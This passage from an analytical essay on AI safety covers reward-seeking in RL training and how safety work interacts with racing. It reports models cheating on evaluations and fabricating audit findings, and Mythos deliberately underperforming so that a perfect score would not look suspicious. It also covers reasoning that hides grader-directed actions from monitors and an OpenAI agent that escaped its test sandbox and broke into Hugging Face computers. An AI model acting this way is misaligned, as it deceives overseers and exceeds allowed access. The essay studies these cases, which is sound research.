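The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the growth was weaker in two of the four main coding tests. In a first attempt to replicate it elsewhere, the blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) compared the open model Olmo 3 before and after this kind of training and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model might only mean that the documents hadn't had their intended effect, since they had needed many attempts to get their own to work. Still, the failed replication is a good reason not to assume that all outcome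 training produces reward-seeking.

The danger in outcome training depends heavily on which behaviour is rewarded, because reinforcement learning can also make good behaviour generalise. OpenAI used it to train models on traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations, and the models also improved in situations outside the training data. They did better than a comparable baseline on over 80% of more than 50 tests.

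### Why reward-seeking might spread

A trait spreads during training if attempts that show it tend to score higher. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for training that favours whichever attempts at a problem beat the group's average. In each batch, a trait's weight grows by

Δ*θ* = *κη* · *π* · *Ā*

Here *π* is the share of attempts that show the trait, *Ā* is how far those attempts score above the group's average, and *κη* is a constant for the training recipe. If attempts with the trait score *g* higher than those without it, then *Ā* = (1 − *π*)*g*, and the growth is proportional to *π*(1 − *π*)*g*. A trait that appears in half of all attempts therefore grows about 25 times as fast as an equally rewarding trait that appears in 1%. Developers could predict some problems by measuring how common a trait is before reinforcement learning begins and how much reward it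 brings.

Varied training may favour reward-seeking. If a model trains on 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on one kind earns reward only there, but the habit of asking what the grader will check can earn reward on all 100. For a fixed amount of training, adding more kinds of task means less practice at each narrow trick but no less at the general habit. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to show that even if reward-seeking is very rare at first, it comes to dominate when training is varied enough, provided that it gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that practice at ordinary problem-solving doesn't help a reward-seeking model.

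Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, formalises this kind of reasoning in a framework called trait selection decomposition. The framework measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it on several training set-ups. Most arguments about why traits spread are still qualitative, and researchers can use measurements like these to test them. The argument about varied training is worth testing because variety is a standard way to make a model more useful, and it should also favour good general habits, such as careful reading and checking one's work. If variety also favours reward-seeking, developers can't avoid the risk just by training on a wider range of tasks.

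Redwood Research has described a wider family of motives that centre on doing well in training and tests. Its *Fitness-Seekers* says these motives are far from certain to arise, partly because developers can change the training instructions so that well-intentioned models score just as highly. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, also from Redwood, describes ways these motives could lead to humans losing control, but calls its analysis speculative.

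### Models that cheat

The evidence that models exploit badly designed tasks is much stronger. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* put models through four kinds of training with a hidden loophole, such as a score the model could tamper with or a chance to grade itself. The models often learned to use the loophole without being told to.

Reinforcement learning can teach even a safety tool to mislead. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden misbehaviour. When they rewarded it for alarming results or for identifying a hidden behaviour, it learned to make up alarming findings or announce conclusions it hadn't established. It did better, and gave almost no false alarms, when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and half of the training cases had nothing to find.

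Released models cheat too. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tasks that involved breaking into simulated computer systems. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five used shortcuts or forbidden actions, and GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 14.1%. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. NIST, the US standards agency, expects the problem to grow if more capable models also get better at finding new ways to cheat.

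A newer model fits that expectation. Højmark and colleagues cite tests by the evaluation group METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. METR detected more cheating from it than from any other public model tested in the same way. But strong models' scores on PropensityBench varied widely, so breaking rules doesn't seem to follow from capability alone.

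### Reasoning that people can read

Training models to reason in writing before they answer made them much more capable, and it also gave overseers a record of reasoning to inspect. When OpenAI announced its first such model in September 2024, it said that a hidden chain of thought might let people watch for signs that a model was manipulating a user. In the same announcement, which a commenter quotes in the discussion of *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*, OpenAI said it would not train the reasoning itself to follow its policies. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks acceptable may learn to produce such reasoning regardless of what it is going to do.

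Later evidence shows that the reasoning can still be very revealing. The late version of o3 sometimes wrote that it would make the promise and then break it. Højmark and colleagues also describe a case from Anthropic's own account of its Mythos model, which had gained unauthorised access to the right answers but deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". GLM-5.3's reasoning likewise revealed thoughts about its future training that nobody had set out to look for.

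Models' written reasoning is also incomplete. In tests for reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30–32% of their written reasoning but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of cases. So in at least 7% of cases, the model took such an action without mentioning the grader in its reasoning. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's measurements of models' internal activity. A monitor detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the task nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training, and suppressing the internal signal for the grader changed the model's behavior and reduced the reward it earned.

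According to *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026), overseers would like to know whether any given chain of thought is "load-bearing" or only justifies an answer the model had already settled on. Reasoning is more likely to be load-bearing when the problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing things down. A long plan to deceive someone might therefore show up in the written reasoning, while a quick decision to please a grader might not. For now, alarming reasoning is good evidence of a problem, but its absence is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

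Readable reasoning is safer than an equally powerful method that nobody can read, because it gives overseers evidence about the model. If developers switched to an unreadable method to save time or computing power, models could keep the capability, but overseers would lose that evidence.

### Software flaws

An AI system that finds software flaws can help both attackers and defenders, so its effect on safety depends on who acts first. Suppose a company needs ten days to write a repair and its customers need another ten to install it, while attackers need 30 days to exploit the flaw. The customers are protected ten days before an attack is ready. Now suppose AI makes both the repair and the attack ten times faster, so the repair takes one day and the attack takes three. The customers still need ten days to install the repair because they have to test it and find a time to restart their machines,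 so they are exposed for eight days.

Defenders have one lasting advantage, because a company can search its own program for flaws before anyone else sees it. This could make new software much safer. Old hospital equipment and neglected factory controls benefit much more slowly, and not at all if nobody updates them.

An incident in July 2026 combined this skill with long-running action and a goal set by a test. According to *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026), an OpenAI agent was being tested on its hacking ability, and OpenAI had relaxed some of its usual restrictions for the test. The agent left what was supposed to be an isolated system, exploited a previously unknown flaw and broke into computers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It apparently had no political aim or wish for freedom. It was very good at finding flaws, and the test's limits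 failed to contain it.

### What makes an advance riskier

An advance is riskier if it weakens people's ability to check or stop a system. A model's awareness of tests weakens that ability directly, persuasion could weaken it by influencing the people in charge, and robots that replace human workers would remove the workers' power to refuse. Readable reasoning makes systems easier to check or stop. The evidence on test awareness is fairly good, because the late version of o3 kept its promise far more often when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The evidence on persuasion is much weaker.

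Advances that let a system do more between checks also raise risk, especially if nobody can undo the results. The Hugging Face break-in shows that this risk exists outside the laboratory. But its size depends on how often agents make serious errors during long tasks, and most of the experiments on reward-seeking used short tasks.

Risk also depends on whether harm can spread faster than protection. With AI that finds software flaws, this can happen wherever installing patches takes longer than launching attacks. An AI agent has already exploited a previously unknown flaw, but one case is weak evidence about whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

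The risk from outcome training depends mainly on how easily a model can earn the reward without doing the task. Experiments support this well for cheating on particular tasks, and Rosu and Wang's auditor shows that a better reward can prevent some of that cheating. The evidence that such training produces a general drive to please graders is much weaker. It comes mainly from one o3 training run, and the attempt to repeat the result on Olmo 3 failed.

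There is less direct evidence about automated AI research than about the other advances, but it may matter most because it could bring all of them sooner. How dangerous it is depends on whether testing, repair and regulation speed up too, and at least some of that work still has to wait for people.

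## Building more capable systems in order to make AI safer

Some people who worry about fast AI progress deliberately contribute to it, and not only for money. They may think that researchers can study the important failures only in the most capable models, that holding back now would lead to a faster jump later, or that capable AI systems will do much of the safety research themselves.

### Studying the most capable models

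Anthropic made the case for access to the most capable models in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Its first premise is that safety researchers need experiments, because there are too many possible systems and failures to work everything out "from the armchair alone". It then gives four reasons why the experiments need frontier models, meaning the most capable ones in existence:

- The most serious failures may appear only in systems near human level.
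- Some safety methods work only on large models. Examples are debate and constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.
- The aim is to make future models safe, so researchers have to know how methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to produce convincing evidence of it.

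The argument also depends on what kind of institution does the research. Anthropic said that someone must work with large models while putting safety first, and must be able to build new safety methods into real systems quickly. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, wrote in *The Checklist* that the company's ability to do safety work depends "in large part on our access to frontier technology". He listed a shortage of computing power and a failed training run among the threats to that work. OpenAI similarly said in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

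Later evidence supports the claim that some failures appear only in capable models. In 2017, for example, nobody could have observed a model reasoning about its grader, because no model could do it. This is a reason for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but outside researchers can have access without building the models themselves. Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Such access only partly substitutes for building models, since outsiders depend on the company's permission and don't decide how it trains its models.

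Christiano defended RLHF against the charge of speeding up AI, but he was much less willing to defend building bigger models sooner for the sake of safety. He thought researchers should do the work that goes well at the current scale, design experiments that detect problems faster, and prepare to study more capable models when they arrive. Building a bigger model is a deliberate attempt to increase capability, so it speeds up AI more than work that does so incidentally. Most of the research can also wait. The first people to study a new model find the easy results, but those results would still be there a year later, and Christiano thought researchers tend to overvalue finding them first. He called the question complicated, though he found OpenAI's and Anthropic's arguments unpersuasive.

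If building capable models sooner brings forward the first model worth studying and the first dangerous one equally, the time between them doesn't get any longer. A safety-minded company gains time only by getting ahead of its competitors and then using some of that lead for safety work.

Anthropic acknowledged much of this in 2023. It said it had to avoid speeding up "the deployment of dangerous technologies", and that it generally didn't publish its capability research. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Christiano considered this a reasonable model for other companies, because Anthropic could study a conversational system without generating the excitement that ChatGPT later did. By March 2023 Anthropic had begun deploying Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

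The strategy also depends on how difficult safety turns out to be. If it is easy, frontier research isn't urgent. If it is practically impossible, Anthropic said its role would be to gather evidence of this and warn others, but it also said the signs might be sudden and hard to spot. Frontier experiments help most if the danger is real, shows up in time and has a solution researchers can find.

### The dispute over Anthropic's strategy

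By September 2026 Anthropic was no longer behind. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote that it was winning the AI race and asked whether the leading company should set the pace. A company can do frontier safety research from a close second place, so being first needs further justification.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls his justification the "race to the top". The idea is that a leading company can show that careful practices are compatible with commercial success, which puts pressure on others to copy them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he gives hiring as an example. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

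Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and he says in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. So the extra influence a company gains from being first rather than a close second has to outweigh the extra acceleration. His evidence for that influence is his own experience of hiring. A better test would be to find out when each large developer adopted each safety practice, then check whether the practices spread from Anthropic and whether they spread faster once it was in the lead.

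Criticism grew as Anthropic prepared to go public. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had done research at Anthropic and OpenAI for three years, was resigning because he thought both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

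In October the safety advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of Anthropic's actions that he thought were hard to reconcile with its warnings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the list and Amodei's answer. The list included $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei called the deals and the research spending ordinary business, and agreed that the company could have handled some other items better, including the remark. He thought that the company's costly decisions in favour of safety far outweighed the actions on the list. His examples included strict safeguards against biological weapons, a delay to the Mythos model and support for SB 53, a California AI law.

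The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026. It says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI that could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and concludes that it "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the three charges behind it:

- Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it.
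- In February 2026 it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it should slow development or strengthen safeguards, by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week, including Krueger, Soares, Hadfield-Menell and Geoffrey Irving, whose team at OpenAI completed an early project applying RLHF to language models. The signatories want very different things. Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, while Holly Elmore runs a group that campaigns for a pause. The count therefore shows that many people distrust Anthropic's safety claims, but not what they think the company should do instead.

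The charge about pausing is the most serious because a commitment to pause was part of the original case for building frontier models. In 2023 Anthropic planned to promise publicly that it would develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. Amodei has defended the newer policy as necessary for flexibility. A company may well need to revise its policy as it learns more, but a promise to stop is most useful when stopping has become expensive, and a flexible policy makes it easier to continue.

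Soares raised a different objection the day after the statement. Leaders of AI companies say they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Soares argues that anyone who takes on building superintelligence has an even greater responsibility to try to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He doesn't claim to know whether the leaders' reasoning justifies building it.

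Amodei's second essay, published twelve days after the statement, goes some way towards this. He proposes laws that would require outside testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent fully self-improving AI, and says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. He still rejects a pause, arguing that it is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The proposals also partly answer Karpf, since a law would take some decisions about pace away from the leading company.

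### When delay buys useful time

The overhang argument makes any plan for slowing down look less attractive. An overhang is unused potential that builds up while progress is held back and that developers can later release quickly. Christiano used the idea to defend RLHF, arguing that if researchers had kept AI systems less useful, people would have underestimated them for longer, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they noticed. He also thought that a world already spending $10 billion to train a transformative system has less room for a sudden increase than one spending $1 billion.

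The argument assumes that chips, algorithms and available money keep accumulating during the delay, that developers can use them quickly afterwards, and that the time lost near the end is worth more than the time gained at the start. Christiano believed the last of these because he expected most effective safety work to happen when systems were close to being dangerous and could show the failures that researchers want to study.

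A simple calculation shows how much timing matters. Suppose the best current model has a capability level of 1, systems become dangerous at level 1,000, and the level normally rises tenfold a year. Better chips and algorithms alone would raise it threefold a year, and higher spending accounts for the rest. If developers train nothing more capable for two years while chips and algorithms keep improving, they will then be able to train a model nine times as capable on the same budget, all in one jump.

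| Policy | Dangerous systems arrive after | Time with systems at level 100 or above before then |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 3 years | 1 year |
| Two-year hold now, then no limits | About 4 years | 1 year |
| Two-year hold at level 100, then no limits | About 4 years | About 2 years |
| Two-year hold at level 100, then at most tenfold growth a year | 5 years | 3 years |

A hold now gains one year instead of two, and that year comes while systems are still weak. A hold at level 100 produces the same arrival date but doubles the time with the most informative systems. However, it ends with a jump from 100 to 900, which leaves little time to test the systems in between. If developers had saved the money they would have spent during the hold, they could jump to 10,000, far past the danger point. A limit on growth after the hold prevents this, so how a delay ends can matter as much as how long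 it lasts.

The overhang argument was better in 2023 than it is now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei compares studying the alignment of 2023's models to learning human psychology from bacteria, but calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks an extra year or two before systems reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use it for alignment. He was also responding to events that summer, when AI systems had begun to speed up AI research noticeably. He feared that within 6–12 months a group of agents like those that broke into Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

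Two of Christiano's premises have also weakened. A developer can increase a $1 billion budget tenfold much more easily than $500 billion in deals, so there is less unused money left to spend. And if the best models now do much of the work of improving algorithms, holding those models back should slow that improvement too. The supply of chips would still grow unless an agreement covered them.

People also disagree about how long a delay has to be. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, not one or two. The United States' lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China raced anyway, he would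 want the United States to resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

If only one company or country stops, the field may hardly slow down, and the main effect may be a change of leader. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the argument for racing as a game with illustrative payoffs. Two countries that both hold back get 3 each, and two that both race get 2 each. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this argument because they think racing is much more dangerous than the payoffs imply, and because racing makes a rival more likely to race, while cooperation and deterrence can make it less likely.

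### AI systems as safety researchers

A year of delay would be much more valuable if AI systems could do many years of safety research in that time. OpenAI's former plan, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, was to build an automated alignment researcher at about human level and use it to align more powerful systems. Google DeepMind also expects future AI to help people supervise other AI systems.

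A plan to have AI systems do safety research works only if the systems become useful for it before they become too dangerous to rely on. People also have to be able to tell good research from bad, and companies have to assign enough systems to the work. OpenAI's record on the last point is discouraging. It disbanded the team responsible for its plan in 2024, reportedly without ever giving the team the 20% of its computing power it had promised.

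In essays from 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished the capability frontier, meaning how capable the best existing systems are, from the safety range, meaning how capable a system people can develop without unacceptable danger. The danger becomes unacceptable when the frontier moves beyond the range. Safety research extends the range, restraint holds the frontier back, and good risk evaluation shows where both are. AI labour can help with all three, but it can also push the frontier forward.

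As an illustration, suppose the frontier stands at 10 and rises by 4 points a year, while the range stands at 14 and rises by 2. The frontier passes the range in two years, at level 18. If AI makes both kinds of research three times as fast, this happens in eight months, at the same level. AI labour that helps both sides equally therefore only makes the frontier pass the range sooner. To prevent this without any restraint, AI in this example would have to speed up safety research at least twice as much as capability research.

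Automating safety research should be easiest where results can be scored. An agent trying to reduce sycophancy can test hundreds of methods and keep whichever scores best. No equivalent score exists for whether a proposal would keep a much more capable system honest when nobody can check its work, so someone has to judge the reasoning behind the proposal.

Poor judgement is especially harmful when there are many ideas to review. Suppose AI systems write 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are useful. A reviewer who judges each one correctly 60% of the time will accept 30 useful proposals and 380 useless ones. About 7% of the accepted proposals are then useful, barely more than the original 5%. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time would raise that share to about 17%. More AI labour would mostly give both reviewers more proposals to read.

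AI labour could also speed up capability research more than safety research, because capability research often has a clear measure of success, such as a correct proof or working code. Suppose AI makes scorable work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. If 80% of capability research is scorable, it speeds up about 3.6 times overall. If only half of safety research is scorable, it speeds up about 1.8 times. The example above needed the reverse of this ratio. In practice, capability research also requires judgement and has to wait for computing power, so the difference may be smaller.

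A further problem arises if the AI researcher has learned to seek approval from whoever grades it. Rosu and Wang's auditing model learned to make up alarming findings when its reward favoured them. An automated alignment researcher could learn to write proposals that reviewers like, and weak reviewers would have trouble noticing this. Anthropic argued in 2023 that alignment work helps here by making AI assistants more honest. That is plausible, but it means people must solve part of the alignment problem before they can safely hand the rest to AI.

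Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing makes alignment research less likely to succeed, even if that research depends on frontier progress. Faster development gives researchers less time to use systems at each capability level before more dangerous ones arrive. If AI becomes useful for safety research at level 100 and dangerous at level 1,000, researchers have a year to use it when capability grows tenfold a year, but only six months when it grows a hundredfold. They can keep using an old model after a new one appears, but that helps little once the new one is out of control.

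Slowing the development of more capable models doesn't have to slow research by existing ones. If chips keep accumulating during a hold, a developer could use them to run more copies of an already tested model for safety research, though the stockpile also creates the risk of a sudden jump in capabilities. The copies would get in each other's way to some extent, as Trammell expects of any large group of researchers, and people would still have to judge their work. The developer would also have to choose to use the chips this way rather than to train its next model.

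## When safety work makes risky deployment or misuse more likely

A developer that does safety research may use the results to take more risk, a response known as risk compensation. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) recounts two examples from outside AI. Peltzman found in 1975 that drivers became more aggressive after seatbelts became compulsory, which cancelled part of the protection, and later researchers linked compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey to rougher play. An AI developer could similarly release a system earlier, sell it more widely or give it more freedom to act.

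### More deployments of a safer system

In the household-robot example, halving each robot's accident rate while tripling the number of robots led to 50% more accidents. The arithmetic is nearly the same for a catastrophe that can happen only once. If each deployment of a powerful system independently has probability *p* of causing it, the total risk from *n* deployments is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| | Risk per deployment | Deployments | Total risk |
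|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safety work | 1% | 10 | 9.6% |
| Safer, same number | 0.5% | 10 | 4.9% |
| Safer, twice as many | 0.5% | 20 | 9.5% |
| Safer, three times as many | 0.5% | 30 | 14.0% |

As long as the risks are small, safety work lowers total risk if it reduces the risk per deployment by a larger factor than it increases the number of deployments. If a method makes each deployment ten times safer, total risk falls as long as the number of deployments grows less than tenfold.

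Growth can be less harmful than the table suggests, for two reasons. Thirty copies of one model probably share the same faults, so they don't give thirty independent chances of disaster. A new deployment may also replace something worse. If Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, each driverless trip that replaces a human-driven one makes the roads safer. But a system powerful enough to threaten everyone may not be replacing anything as dangerous.

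Compensation also depends on who moves first. *Notes on risk compensation* describes a simple game in which a laboratory fixes its safety effort and level of capability before outsiders add more safety work. Outside work can only help in this game, because the laboratory can't respond to it. A real laboratory can revise its choices after seeing the outside work. For example, a company that had planned ten months of testing might cut this to six after an academic group publishes four months' worth of results.

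People also disagree about how large the danger is. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, this doesn't change the basic logic if one side thinks every risk is, for example, half as large as the other side does. Disagreement about how much additional safety work achieves matters more, because a developer that overrates a new method may take on more risk than the method removes.

### Systems that nobody would otherwise release

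Safety research can also lead developers to release a system they would otherwise have kept in the laboratory. A cleaning robot that occasionally kills a baby couldn't be sold, and developers who thought their system would kill them wouldn't switch it on. Safety work weakens both reasons for holding back. This is good if the system is safe enough, but developers would bear only a tiny part of the loss from human extinction, so they are likely to accept more risk than they should.

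Suppose a company releases a system only if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 5%. Its newest system has a 20% chance, and outside researchers find a method that lowers this to 4%. If the company would otherwise have kept the system switched off, the research raises the risk from zero to 4%. If it would have released the system anyway, perhaps because it had underestimated the danger, the research cuts the risk from 20% to 4%. If *q* is the chance of release without the method, the expected risk is 20% × *q* without the research and 4% with it, so the research helps if *q* is above 20%. More generally, *q* has to exceed the new risk divided by the old one, so a method that reduces the risk only slightly helps only if the company was already very likely to release the system.

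The argument is most worrying if failures appear suddenly. Suppose weak systems make visible mistakes that researchers can fix, while a much stronger system fails in a new way. Fixing the early mistakes makes the products profitable and gives developers a good record, so they expect the next system to be safe too. Without those fixes, perhaps nobody would have paid for the stronger system. If failures get worse gradually, each improvement reduces the damage, and developers get some warning.

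The benefit of more safety research also depends on how hard alignment is. If it is extremely hard, a little more research barely changes the chance of success but may still help to sell the product. If it is easy, developers will probably succeed without the extra work. Additional research does the most good when the difficulty is in between, because it could then determine whether the system is safe. The worst case is when alignment is very hard, developers don't know that, and partial safety is useless.

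Safety work that companies would soon have done anyway can't change the release date by much. Theoretical research that no company would have paid for can do more good or more harm. It could supply a missing piece of a real solution, or the one piece that makes an almost-safe system profitable.

### Less time for treaties

Earlier release also leaves less time for treaties, which was Critch's objection to alignment research. He expected that once companies could make powerful AI do what an individual customer wants, economic and political pressure would push them to sell it widely instead of keeping it to themselves, a result he called an "alignment revolution". Society could then become so complicated, and change so quickly, that people could no longer follow it and would have to rely on algorithms to hold other algorithms accountable. Critch thought it a terrible idea to leave the design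 of that system of accountability to future AI, because people would be less able to check whether the AI's answers were reasonable.

How much the lost time matters depends on what governments would have done with it. Suppose, for example, that they have a 10% chance each year of agreeing on a good treaty, and that the risk of catastrophe is 5% with a treaty and 20% without one. If powerful systems arrive in ten years, there is a 65% chance of a treaty by then and the overall risk is 10.2%. If alignment research brings the systems forward by two years, the chance of a treaty falls to 57% and the risk rises to 11.5%. To bring the overall risk back to 10.2%, the research would have to cut the risk by about a ninth both with and without a treaty. A good alignment method should manage that easily, but a method that only makes products more pleasant to use would not.

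The calculation assumes that governments make steady diplomatic progress whatever AI can do, but they may act mainly in response to systems they can see. Amodei's call for slower development, for instance, came after AI had begun to speed up AI research. If deployment also prompts negotiation, deploying two years earlier loses less than two years of diplomacy. Critch's argument is strongest for systems that become widespread before anyone understands why a treaty is necessary.

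### When only careful developers adopt a method

A safety method that uses a lot of resources may also change which company is ahead. Suppose there are two equally advanced companies, one careful and one reckless, and a new test that finds real faults but takes up a tenth of a company's computing power. The careful company adopts the test, but the reckless one doesn't because no law requires it. The reckless company pulls ahead, attracts more investment and widens its lead by using its better models to speed up its own research. Because the test was invented, the most powerful system in the world then belongs to a more reckless company than it otherwise would.

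Anthropic is an awkward case for this argument because it presents itself as unusually careful, yet by September 2026 it was leading the AI race. Its critics could reply that it stayed ahead partly by weakening its safety commitments, as one would expect if caution slows a company down.

A careful company that falls behind may not stay careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also reacted to their opponent's last move. A laboratory game can't show how a company's board would behave, but it gives some reason to doubt that a developer's level of caution is fixed.

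The model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that subsidising a careful developer doesn't reliably improve safety unless that developer is much more safety-conscious than its competitors. If it is only slightly more careful, the subsidy may mainly intensify the race between them.

### Racing to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to work out when competition makes developers take fewer precautions. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

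A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, cutting precautions by a tiny amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), with *s* capped at 1.

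The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *μ* is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the risk in these cases. Information also raises it, because a team has more reason to cut precautions if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind.

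Armstrong and colleagues didn't include safety research as a separate factor, but their equations imply what happens when it lets teams take the same precautions with less delay. If researchers halve the speed that a team gives up for any level of precautions, the effect is the same as doubling *μ*. For two bitter rivals (an enmity of 1) that know only their own capability, the risk in this model falls from 67% to 33%.

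### Racing to build the better system

Safety research may not reduce risk if developers use it to build more powerful systems. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a 2022 model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which companies trade safety against performance. In the model, a safety breakthrough makes a system safer at any given level of performance. Companies can respond by building more powerful and riskier systems to beat their rivals, which can cancel the entire safety gain.

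In a simple example, two companies compete, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of their combined performance. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability (performance ÷ *K*), where a higher *K* means better safety knowledge. A company gets nothing if it loses or causes a disaster. Both companies will then choose a performance of *K*/3. A breakthrough that doubles *K* from 3 to 6 therefore raises their chosen performance from 1 to 2 and leaves the risk of disaster at one in three.

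If no company can build a system with a performance above 1.2, both companies go up to this limit after the breakthrough and stop, and the risk falls to 1.2/6, or 20%. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety breakthroughs may be most useful when companies are reckless, because reckless companies are already building the most powerful systems they can. More careful companies can respond to a breakthrough by building more powerful systems, so only large breakthroughs are sure to help. A breakthrough can even leave total risk higher than before, but only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely to hold. The model leaves out the possibility that safety research itself raises the limit on performance.

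A more recent model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), separates two kinds of safety progress. Two firms can each advance at any speed from 0 to 1, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold, but if either goes above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own progress and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's.

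In the simplest version, the chance of disaster per unit of time above the threshold is a constant, *λ*. The result then depends on two cutoffs:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain lasting restraint.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, restraint is an equilibrium and a permanent race isn't.
- Between the two cutoffs, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

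If *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. With *λ* at 1.1, the firms can stay at the threshold and run no risk. If researchers then make it less dangerous to exceed the threshold, lowering *λ* to 0.45, lasting restraint becomes impossible. In a permanent race, even this lower risk eventually makes disaster nearly certain. But if researchers instead make the threshold itself advance faster, raising *g* to 0.8, the cutoffs drop to 0.2 and 0.4. Restraint is then an equilibrium even with *λ* at 0.45, because the firms give up less by waiting.

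Safety research favours restraint when it lets firms build more capable systems safely, but it can encourage racing if it only makes recklessness less deadly. Research often does both. For example, a better way to shut down a misbehaving model might make the next generation safe to use, or it might just persuade a company to risk deploying a model before knowing whether it is safe.

Firms also need to know what their rivals are doing. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, firms would stop if their rivals did, but every equilibrium ends in disaster if they have little trust in each other's rationality. They can coordinate best when each sees immediately that the other has stopped. Knowing that a rival has stopped can reassure a team, even though, as in the earlier finding, knowing that a rival is close can make it reckless.

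### How much safety knowledge helps in a race

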